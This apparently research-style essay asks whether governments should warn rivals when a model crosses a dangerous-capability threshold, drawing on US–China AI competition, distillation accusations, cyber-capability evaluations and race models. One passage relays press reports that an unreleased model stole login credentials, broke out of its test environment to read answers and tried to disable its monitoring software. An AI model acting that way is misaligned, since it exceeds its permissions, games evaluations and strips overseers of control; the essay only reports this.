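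*Telling allies only* gives friendly countries time to prepare and leaves the rival out. Access to Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos Preview, followed roughly this pattern. Project Glasswing included no Chinese institution, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. By mid-July it had lifted the restriction on Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, so allies could be shut out too. These measures kept the models from China, but China could still learn of the capability because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview publicly. A secret warning to allies would be harder to contain, because each new recipient could leak it. If it leaked, the rival would learn of the capability without getting the protective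 advice, and would know that the sender had chosen to exclude it.

### What secrecy costs, and which facts matter

Supporters of warning reply that a rival that is told nothing will assume the worst, and Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq illustrates this. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his security. He feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

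But Iraq was openly refusing a demand. A government that doesn't mention a secret test result isn't refusing anyone, and its rival may not notice anything. Its silence would look more like Iraq's if the two countries had agreed to report crossings, or if the rival had asked directly.

A column carried by Jewish World Review in September 2026 suggested a smaller remedy, in which each government would learn enough about what the other fears from AI, and how it manages the danger, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse to race. They could share much of this information without reporting any particular model.

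Whether silence or warning is safer depends partly on how large the rival thinks the lead is. Qi cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A Chinese official who believes the countries are nearly even would be alarmed to learn of a far more capable unreleased American model, and silence would keep that official calm. But an official who already fears an 18-month gap may be racing because of the silence.

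The effect of a warning also depends on whether the rival could race any harder. Dodge and Hochberg describe China as already trying to speed up while slowing everyone else down. If it is doing all it can, a warning can't add much. The case for silence is stronger if China is still holding something back, such as money it could spend or time it could cut from safety tests. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3 suggests that its developers are taking some care that they could abandon.

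The case for silence depends, third, on what keeps the rival behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. McGuire, though he favours pressure on China, also calls computing power the most critical input. If they are right, news of a crossing would not by itself let China catch up, because it would still lack the chips. If China instead lacks a method, a hint in a warning could save its developers months.

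## How much a warning adds to what a rival already knows

A warning can speed up a rival only through its *marginal information*, which is whatever the rival did not already know. If Chinese officials already know that an American laboratory has built the network-hacking model, they gain almost nothing from hearing that it exists. They may still learn from the warning when testers discovered the ability, or how often the attacks succeeded.

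### The rival's other sources

Governments have several ways besides warnings to learn about each other's AI. One is the system card, a document in which a developer publishes a new model's test results.

| Source | What a rival can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | What the models on sale can do | Stronger models still inside the laboratory |
| System cards and risk reports | The developer's own test results, sometimes for unreleased models | Anything the developer cuts |
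| Announced results from unreleased models | That a stronger model exists, and one thing it did | Its other abilities, and how reliable it is |
| Staff who talk or change jobs | Rumours, methods and worries | Exact figures |
| Chips and data centres | How large a model the other side could train | What the finished model can do |
| Espionage | Potentially anything, including the model itself | Whatever the spies can't reach |

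Chinese developers probably know the released American models very well. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory behind September's disputed copying accusation, alleges that the six firms sent these models millions of requests from late 2024 onwards. The firms allegedly used cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies to get around the American companies' regional restrictions. This method works only on a model that outsiders can query, so it would reveal nothing directly about an unreleased one.

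Large-scale training is hard to hide. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which Barnett thinks makes it much easier to track, although smuggled chips and chips at military sites could escape notice. Barnett also points out that few researchers can advance the frontier. A government that recruited many of them for a secret programme would struggle to hide their disappearance.

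### The gap between released and unreleased models

Developers use their best models before selling them. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that the model Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reported that his team brought some plans forward by six months with Astra's help.

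Rivals could learn from Anthropic's public risk report for August that the company had a better system than it was selling. The report gave scores for an unreleased system, "Model 2". On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

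*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, drew on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some results from unreleased models were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

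Two days later the story was available in Chinese. 虎嗅网's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) ("AI's 'Oppenheimer' moment") reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had stolen login credentials, broken out of its test environment to read the answers, and tried to switch off the software monitoring it. A Chinese official who read the article would have learned little from being warned only that American laboratories had unreleased models with dangerous hacking skills. But the story relied on anonymous insiders, so a sceptical official could still have doubted it.

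The number of months between internal and released models is harder to estimate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI, examined an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. If Washington had warned Beijing when METR ran its tests, the warning would have come one to five weeks before the announcement. It would have preceded press coverage by less time, if at all, because Fortune reported in late March that a data leak had revealed the model, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

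METR also could not say exactly how capable the model was. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human at least 16 hours, with a likely range of 8.5 to 55 hours. An honest warning based on these tests would therefore have given Beijing only a rough idea of the model's capabilities.

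A delay of the same length between a model's internal use and its public release now keeps more progress from the public. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. If a laboratory releases each model three months after its staff start using it, the public is missing what used to be six months of progress if the pace has doubled, or about four months if it is 1.4 times as fast.

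The delay could also lengthen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expects leading laboratories to hold back more because releasing a model takes work that doesn't help their research, such as building filters against misuse, designing products and dealing with lawyers and cloud partners. Some of the people who spoke to Mills were already debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

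If Patel is right, released models will become a poorer guide to the frontier, and rivals will learn more from warnings. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which hidden progress also makes it harder for competitors to slow down together. As a remedy, Patel proposes a law that would forbid a laboratory to use a model to build a successor until that model has been in public use for at least 90 days. Rivals could then test most models for themselves. But Patel would let laboratories make the public versions refuse to do frontier AI research, so rivals might not be able to test the ability most relevant to a race.

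### Headlines and details

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

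Scripps News, a general news outlet, reported the main finding the same day in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic evidently thought that rivals could gain more from the evidence than from the finding itself. It may have been too cautious, since companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons that have little to do with what would help a competitor. But a warning can also separate the finding from the evidence. The fact that a model has crossed a threshold may add little to what a rival that follows the news already knows, while detailed test results could add a great deal.

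Public reports can also leave out the developer's doubts. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. A rival who saw only the public statement would not have known how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

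### What spies could already know

The leading American laboratories are poorly protected against foreign governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December on security reviews of the two companies. People familiar with the matter put both at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. The scale measures how well a developer protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At level 3 a company can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state.

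Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, so a copy would fit on a portable drive. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). AI laboratories are now hiring people from US intelligence to strengthen their defences (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

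Simulations provide some evidence that states would try to steal a frontier model, though weak security does not prove that China has done so. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, in which players acted as governments and AI companies. The theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. But players don't risk prison or war, so they may steal more readily than real officials would.

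A spy could learn of a crossing from a copy of the test report or a conversation with an engineer, without obtaining the model itself. Beijing might therefore find out about some crossings without being warned. But an intelligence service may share what it learns with only a few people, and they may not believe it.

Washington may gain more from a Chinese warning than Beijing would from an American one. American companies publish risk reports and let METR examine them, and their employees talk to reporters. American officials can test the models that Chinese developers release, but they have much less public information about what those developers keep to themselves.

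### Marginal information by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a warning should change a rival's belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the sender would warn if the crossing were real, divided by the probability that it would warn if it weren't. Suppose Washington would warn after 50% of real crossings and, through error or bluff, in 5% of cases with no crossing. The ratio is then 50 ÷ 5 = 10.

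A rival that was already 80% sure of the crossing starts with odds of 4 to 1. The warning multiplies those odds by 10, to 40 to 1, or about 98%. A rival that thought the crossing only 20% likely starts with odds of 1 to 4 and ends with 10 to 4, or about 71%. The warning raises the first rival's estimate by about 18 percentage points and the second's by about 51.

A well-informed rival can react more strongly to a warning than a poorly informed one, because a government's reaction depends on how close it already was to acting as well as on how much it learns. Suppose that Chinese planners would start an emergency programme only if they were at least 90% sure that they were behind. The warning then triggers the programme in the first case but not in the second, even though it changed the planners' belief much less in the first.

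The ratio also depends on where the sender got its information. If American officials merely repeat a newspaper story that Beijing has read, they might send the same message whether or not the story is true. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the warning would add almost nothing. If government testers ran the model themselves, the ratio could be far higher than 10.

### What an official message adds to a known fact

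Even if a rival is certain that the model exists, an official message can add confirmation from a government that would face some consequences for lying. Chinese officials who knew of the model only through a spy could then discuss it openly without exposing their source.

The warning may also include a date, which press reports about unreleased models often lack. An official who thought the model crossed the capability threshold in November, and learns that it did so in June, has to add five months to the estimated lead. If the warning includes test details, Chinese engineers learn much more from them than from an insider's remark that a model is frightening.

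A warning also makes each side aware that the other knows about the model. Before the warning, Beijing may know about the model and Washington may suspect that it does, but both can act as if nothing had happened. Afterwards, Beijing can raise the model in talks and ask what safeguards exist. Chinese leaders also find it harder to ignore calls for a response, because they can no longer claim to be unaware of the model. This could lead to more racing even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

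### What silence reveals

A government may reveal information by staying silent. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In early 1942 Flyorov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to the discovery. He found no responses, and he also found that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

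Flyorov concluded that fission research had become secret because it might lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. American physicists had indeed been withholding their fission papers since 1940. It is unclear how much the letter influenced Stalin, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents in 1941 about a bomb.

Flyorov could infer secret work because he knew what the journals should have contained. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so publication was very unlikely to stop completely without secret work. The war might also have explained the silence, since it had moved many physicists to other research, but it explained the disappearance of this one subject less well. A modern expert might similarly notice that a developer had stopped publishing hacking results, or had released nothing new for a year while it kept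 building data centres.

Economists have studied when staying silent fully reveals a secret. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) consider sellers who can prove the quality of their goods or say nothing. For example, quality might run from 1 to 10, with each level equally common and buyers paying a price equal to the quality they expect.

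1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average quality and pay 5.5. Sellers with quality 6 or more would do better by proving it.
2. Buyers would realise that the remaining silent sellers had quality 1 to 5, and would pay them only 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would then prove it too.
3. The silent sellers would now have quality 1 to 3, and buyers would pay 2. The seller with quality 3 would speak up, and the price for silence would fall to 1.5.
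4. The seller with quality 2 would follow. Only the worst seller would have no reason to speak, so buyers would know that silence meant quality 1.

This result requires strong assumptions. Sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must know that sellers know it. Proof must be free and impossible to fake. Every seller must want to look as good as possible, and buyers must work through every step of the reasoning.

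Governments with dangerous AI meet few of these conditions. A state that wanted to look strong would announce any dangerous model it had, so its silence would suggest that it had none. A state that feared provoking its rival would want to look weak. It would try to prove that it had no dangerous model, and the rival would take silence to mean that it had one. But even a state without such a model can't yet prove that none of its laboratories is hiding one. The rival may also not know whether the state wants to look strong or weak.

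Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence also reveals less when the other side isn't sure that the silent party has any information. From outside, a laboratory that is hiding a crossing looks the same as one that has not run the test. People also infer less from silence than the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, participants were not suspicious enough of those who withheld information.

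### Silence under a duty to notify

An agreement to report crossings would make silence more informative. Suppose, as before, that without a duty to report, Washington warns after 50% of real crossings and in 5% of cases without one. With a duty that it usually obeys, suppose the figures are 90% and 9%. The likelihood ratio of a warning is still 10, so a warning affects the rival's belief as much as before, but silence now divides the rival's odds of a crossing by about 9 instead of about 2.

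| Rival's belief beforehand | After a warning | After silence, no duty | After silence, with a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 68% | 31% |
| 20% | 71% | 12% | 3% |

The duty would also make deception more rewarding, because silence would reassure the rival more. A state that secretly broke the agreement would lower its rival's belief from 80% to 31%, even though the rival was right to worry.

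The rival's other sources limit this deception. If Beijing learned of an unreported crossing from a spy or a newspaper, it would also learn that Washington had broken its promise. With security at level 3 and employees talking to reporters, American officials could not count on keeping the crossing secret for long.

Honest governments could face the same accusation, because experts may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but said that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If a US–China agreement had used that threshold, Washington could have relied on Anthropic's judgement in July and sent no warning. Beijing could then have read METR's review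 in November and concluded that Washington had hidden the fact that the threshold was crossed.

A duty to report would also tempt laboratories to test less, since they can't report what they haven't found. An agreement would therefore need rules on when laboratories must test and who decides disputed results. Without those rules, a rival could not tell whether silence meant that no dangerous model existed or that nobody had looked for one.

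## How quickly rivals copy a capability they know to exist

A warning can tell Chinese officials that an American laboratory has built the network-hacking model, but Chinese developers would still have to build their own. A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches a capability soon after another has shown it to be possible. Several have followed OpenAI and Anthropic within months. Their speed is evidence of what a warning might do only if they had been held back by not knowing that the capability existed.

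### What a follower needs

Four things help a follower copy a capability. If it knows the capability is possible, it can commit people and chips without fearing that the work is hopeless. If it knows the method, it can skip many failed experiments. If it has a copy of the leader's model, or can send that model questions, it can train its own model on the answers. It also needs enough computing power to train and test its own version.

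| How the follower learns of the capability | Shows that the goal can be reached | Reveals the method | Gives access to outputs or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private government warning | Yes, if the recipient believes it | A hint at most | Neither |
| Public announcement of a withheld model | Yes | Whatever the developer publishes | Neither, apart from a few examples |
| Release through the developer's own service | Yes | Little | Outputs |
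| Release of the weights | Yes | Some of it | Both |
| Theft of the weights | Yes | Some of it, more if thieves also take code and notes | Both |

None of these supplies computing power. A warning might help a ministry get money for chips, but the money is useful only if someone will sell the chips.

How much time a warning saves depends on what is holding the follower back. If a developer looks for the method and gathers its chips at the same time, then roughly:

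time to copy = time to decide + the longer of (time to find the method, time to get the chips).

Suppose a developer would take two months to decide to copy a capability, and would then need four months to find the method and seven to get the chips, doing both at once. Copying would take nine months. A convincing warning that removed the two months of hesitation would cut this to seven. A hint that shortened the search for the method to one month would save no more time, because the chips would still take seven. If the developer could get the chips in one month, copying would take six months with neither the warning nor the hint, four with the warning alone, and one with both.

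Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Moonshot, also Chinese, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

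However, a follower can need much less computing power than the leader for its final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5, and scored 145 on Epoch's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

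### Measured lags

Researchers measure how far a follower lags by finding when the leader first had a similar test score. AISI did this for hacking with 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full break-in requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind in the network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such networks and a model may get stuck there through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

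*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a separate Epoch index for hacking. *Import AI 452* (4o4-ai) describes a study that measured hacking ability by how long a task takes a human expert, with ten security professionals helping to estimate the times.

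| Comparison | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | Estimate of October 2025 | 3 on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight behind closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
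| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5 behind closed models, hacking | 2026 | 5.7 | 4o4-ai |
| GLM-5.3 behind closed models, hacking | August 2026 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

In these figures, the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the lag in general ability grew slightly. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from a different index, so it may not mean the lag in hacking has grown again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

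Comparisons of test scores make the gap look smaller. In April Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford's figure of 2.7%. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, so the two figures probably come from different measures. When the best models all do well on a test, a gap of a few points can represent months of progress. Models may also do better on public tests than on unfamiliar ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself.

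A lag in copying a model also excludes the time a government then needs to put it to use. Anthropic argues that a military could field a new AI capability within weeks. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that armies took decades to make full use of electricity and that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. His argument is strong for technologies that require whole organisations to change, but weaker for hacking, where a small team with a capable model could do a lot of damage.

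### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a demanding American school mathematics exam, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favour the ones that work. It also said o1 improved with more training and more time to reason. But it hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

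The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the same exam, compared with 79.2% for the latest version of o1.

DeepSeek already had most of what it needed. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the training algorithm that it later used for R1. The algorithm has a model answer the same problem several times, then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. DeepSeek also had its own strong base model, and applying reinforcement learning to it without first showing it worked examples raised the exam score from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, not counting the base model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek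 had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1.

DeepSeek still learned something from OpenAI. In its R1 paper, it credited o1 as the first model to improve results by reasoning for longer. A company already trying several approaches could have used that news to decide which one should get most of its chips. Two other Chinese developers quickly produced reasoning models, Alibaba in November 2024 and Moonshot on the same day as R1. All three might have been responding to o1 or working from the same published research.

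The frontier had already advanced when R1 came out, because OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month earlier. Epoch AI scores o3 at 146.8 and R1 at 139.3, a gap nearly as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Distillation

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. The developer writes many questions, sends them to the stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Developers often do this with their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run.

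An experiment in DeepSeek's paper shows how much outputs can help. A mid-sized model from Alibaba solved 47% of the exam problems when the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when they trained it on R1's outputs instead. For a model of this size, having good outputs helped much more than knowing the method. But these outputs included R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's.

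DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. In a version of its paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have picked up some of those models' abilities indirectly.

American accusations have since become more detailed. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5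 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

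China denied the similar charge that US agencies made in September, and some Americans have also responded to Anthropic's complaint. Ding cited AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could harm AI development within the United States. Ding also doubted that Anthropic was the right company to complain, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. Neither point shows that the copying didn't happen. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements, is better evidence that it did. The review found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the outputs of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

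Release dates limit how much distillation can explain. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before it. Five weeks could be enough to add a final round of training on Fable's answers, but Moonshot would have had to do most of its work on Kimi K3 before Fable came out. Graphistry's suggestion leaves even less time, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only about three weeks after Opus 4.8.

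### Matching Claude Mythos Preview

Rivals learned from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April that the capability existed, but they couldn't query the model. This makes the case closer to a private warning than the o1 case is.

OpenAI must already have been developing similar capabilities, because GPT-5.5 made a similar jump that month and training a leading model takes much longer than a month. By July, four publicly released closed models could complete the simulated break-in that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish.

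Several early reports said that Chinese developers had also caught up. On 25 June the Chinese security company 360 presented what it called "China's version of Mythos" and said that China "cannot afford to wait" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"*). *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that security researchers in June judged GLM-5.2 equal to Mythos in some kinds of bug-finding.

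Government testers found a much larger gap when they asked the models to carry out attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the simulated company network and 41 real flaws in Chrome's code. In the second test, a model receives a flaw and has to build a working attack, the most serious kind being one that can run any code on the target.

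| | GLM-5.2 (June) | Kimi K3 (16 July) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on browser attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Browser flaws used to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Kimi K3 came out exactly 100 days after the Mythos announcement. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven.

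Z.ai came closer with GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues judged that it could build complete attacks unaided, but Barry places it level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, in January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. Both findings can be true, because a model may sometimes manage a complete attack and still do worse on average. A Chinese developer therefore took a little over four months to match Mythos Preview if one successful kind of attack is enough, and longer if the standard is overall hacking ability.

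Z.ai could not have used Mythos Preview's outputs unless someone with access leaked them or hackers stole them. Axios reported that the Chinese developers were fine-tuning their own models to make them better at hacking. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. It could have used these flaws as training examples.

Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, kept improving their own models. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. Unlike the older network, this one has no route planted for an attacker to find.

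### Whether the announcement caused the copying

A follower may arrive soon after an announcement because it was already nearly there. To find out what the announcement contributed, researchers would need to estimate when the follower would have arrived without it:

time saved = expected date without the announcement − actual date.

If Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, as they have in the past, one should have matched Mythos Preview roughly between early August and early November 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a week into that range. If it matched Mythos Preview, the announcement could have saved Z.ai anywhere from no time to about three months. If it fell short, as Barry's index suggests, there is no sign that the announcement saved any time.

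This calculation has a flaw, because developers also announced or released the earlier models from which AISI measured the lag. If announcements always speed up followers, the usual lag already includes that effect. The comparison can therefore show only whether this announcement had an unusually large effect. AISI also cautioned that its past results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

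DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind the closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks, closer than the open-weight models of 2025 had been. But it came out in April, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, so DeepSeek must have done nearly all the work beforehand. The lag in hacking had therefore started to shrink before anyone outside Anthropic could have responded to Mythos Preview.

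Moonshot's Kimi K3 helps to separate the effect of knowing that a capability exists from the effect of having access to a model's outputs. On general tests, Kimi K3 seemed close to the best American models, which anyone could query. It was far behind in hacking, although Moonshot had known for 100 days what Mythos Preview could do. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, could explain the difference, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so training data taken from Claude would contain few answers to them. Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking, or found it harder to learn than programming.

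Dated records from inside the follower could provide better evidence. If Z.ai started its hacking project in January, the April announcement can't have prompted it, though it might have led the company to add staff or chips. Chinese job advertisements and patents are public, as the Reuters review shows, so researchers could check whether developers began hiring more hacking experts after 7 April. They could also check whether the lag in hacking shrank faster than the lag in other skills after that date. The clearest test would be whether rivals took longer to match capabilities that a developer kept secret for months than ones that were announced, but this would require dated test results from inside several laboratories.

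The effect of a warning also depends on how much of China's progress would continue without American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar division in a mathematical model, but assumes the size of the lag instead of measuring how much each part contributes. If most of the progress depends on American outputs, a secret warning does little to help a follower copy the capability.

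A warning that arrives before a model's release could still help a rival. Suppose the rival normally matches a new model five months after release, and Washington sends a warning two months before release. If the rival has the method and the chips and needs only to know that the effort will succeed, it could finish three months after release. If it has to query the model first, it will still finish five months after release. DeepSeek was close to the first case in September 2024, because it already had a training algorithm and would soon have a strong base model. Moonshot's hacking results look more like the second case.

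## What models of technology races say about revealing the gap

A rival that learns it is behind may be unable to copy the leader any faster, but it can test less and release sooner. The leader may also cut its precautions if it learns that the rival is close. Economists and political scientists have studied both reactions with mathematical models. The researcher specifies the players, their choices and payoffs, and what each player knows, then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The percentages below come from invented inputs, so they show the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but are not forecasts.

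### One choice of safety, three levels of knowledge

The simplest model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses once how much safety *s* to aim for, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

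score = *c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the race safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the team's *enmity* towards the winner. With an enmity of 0.4, a team considers a rival's safe victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

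The model measures capability and safety in the same units, so a gap corresponds to a length of time. If complete safety would delay a team by a year, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.5.

The table gives the results for two teams (*n* = 2) with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Safety in equilibrium, at most 1 | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*) = 1 | 0% |
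| Only its own capability | own capability ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) = own capability ÷ 2 | 33% |
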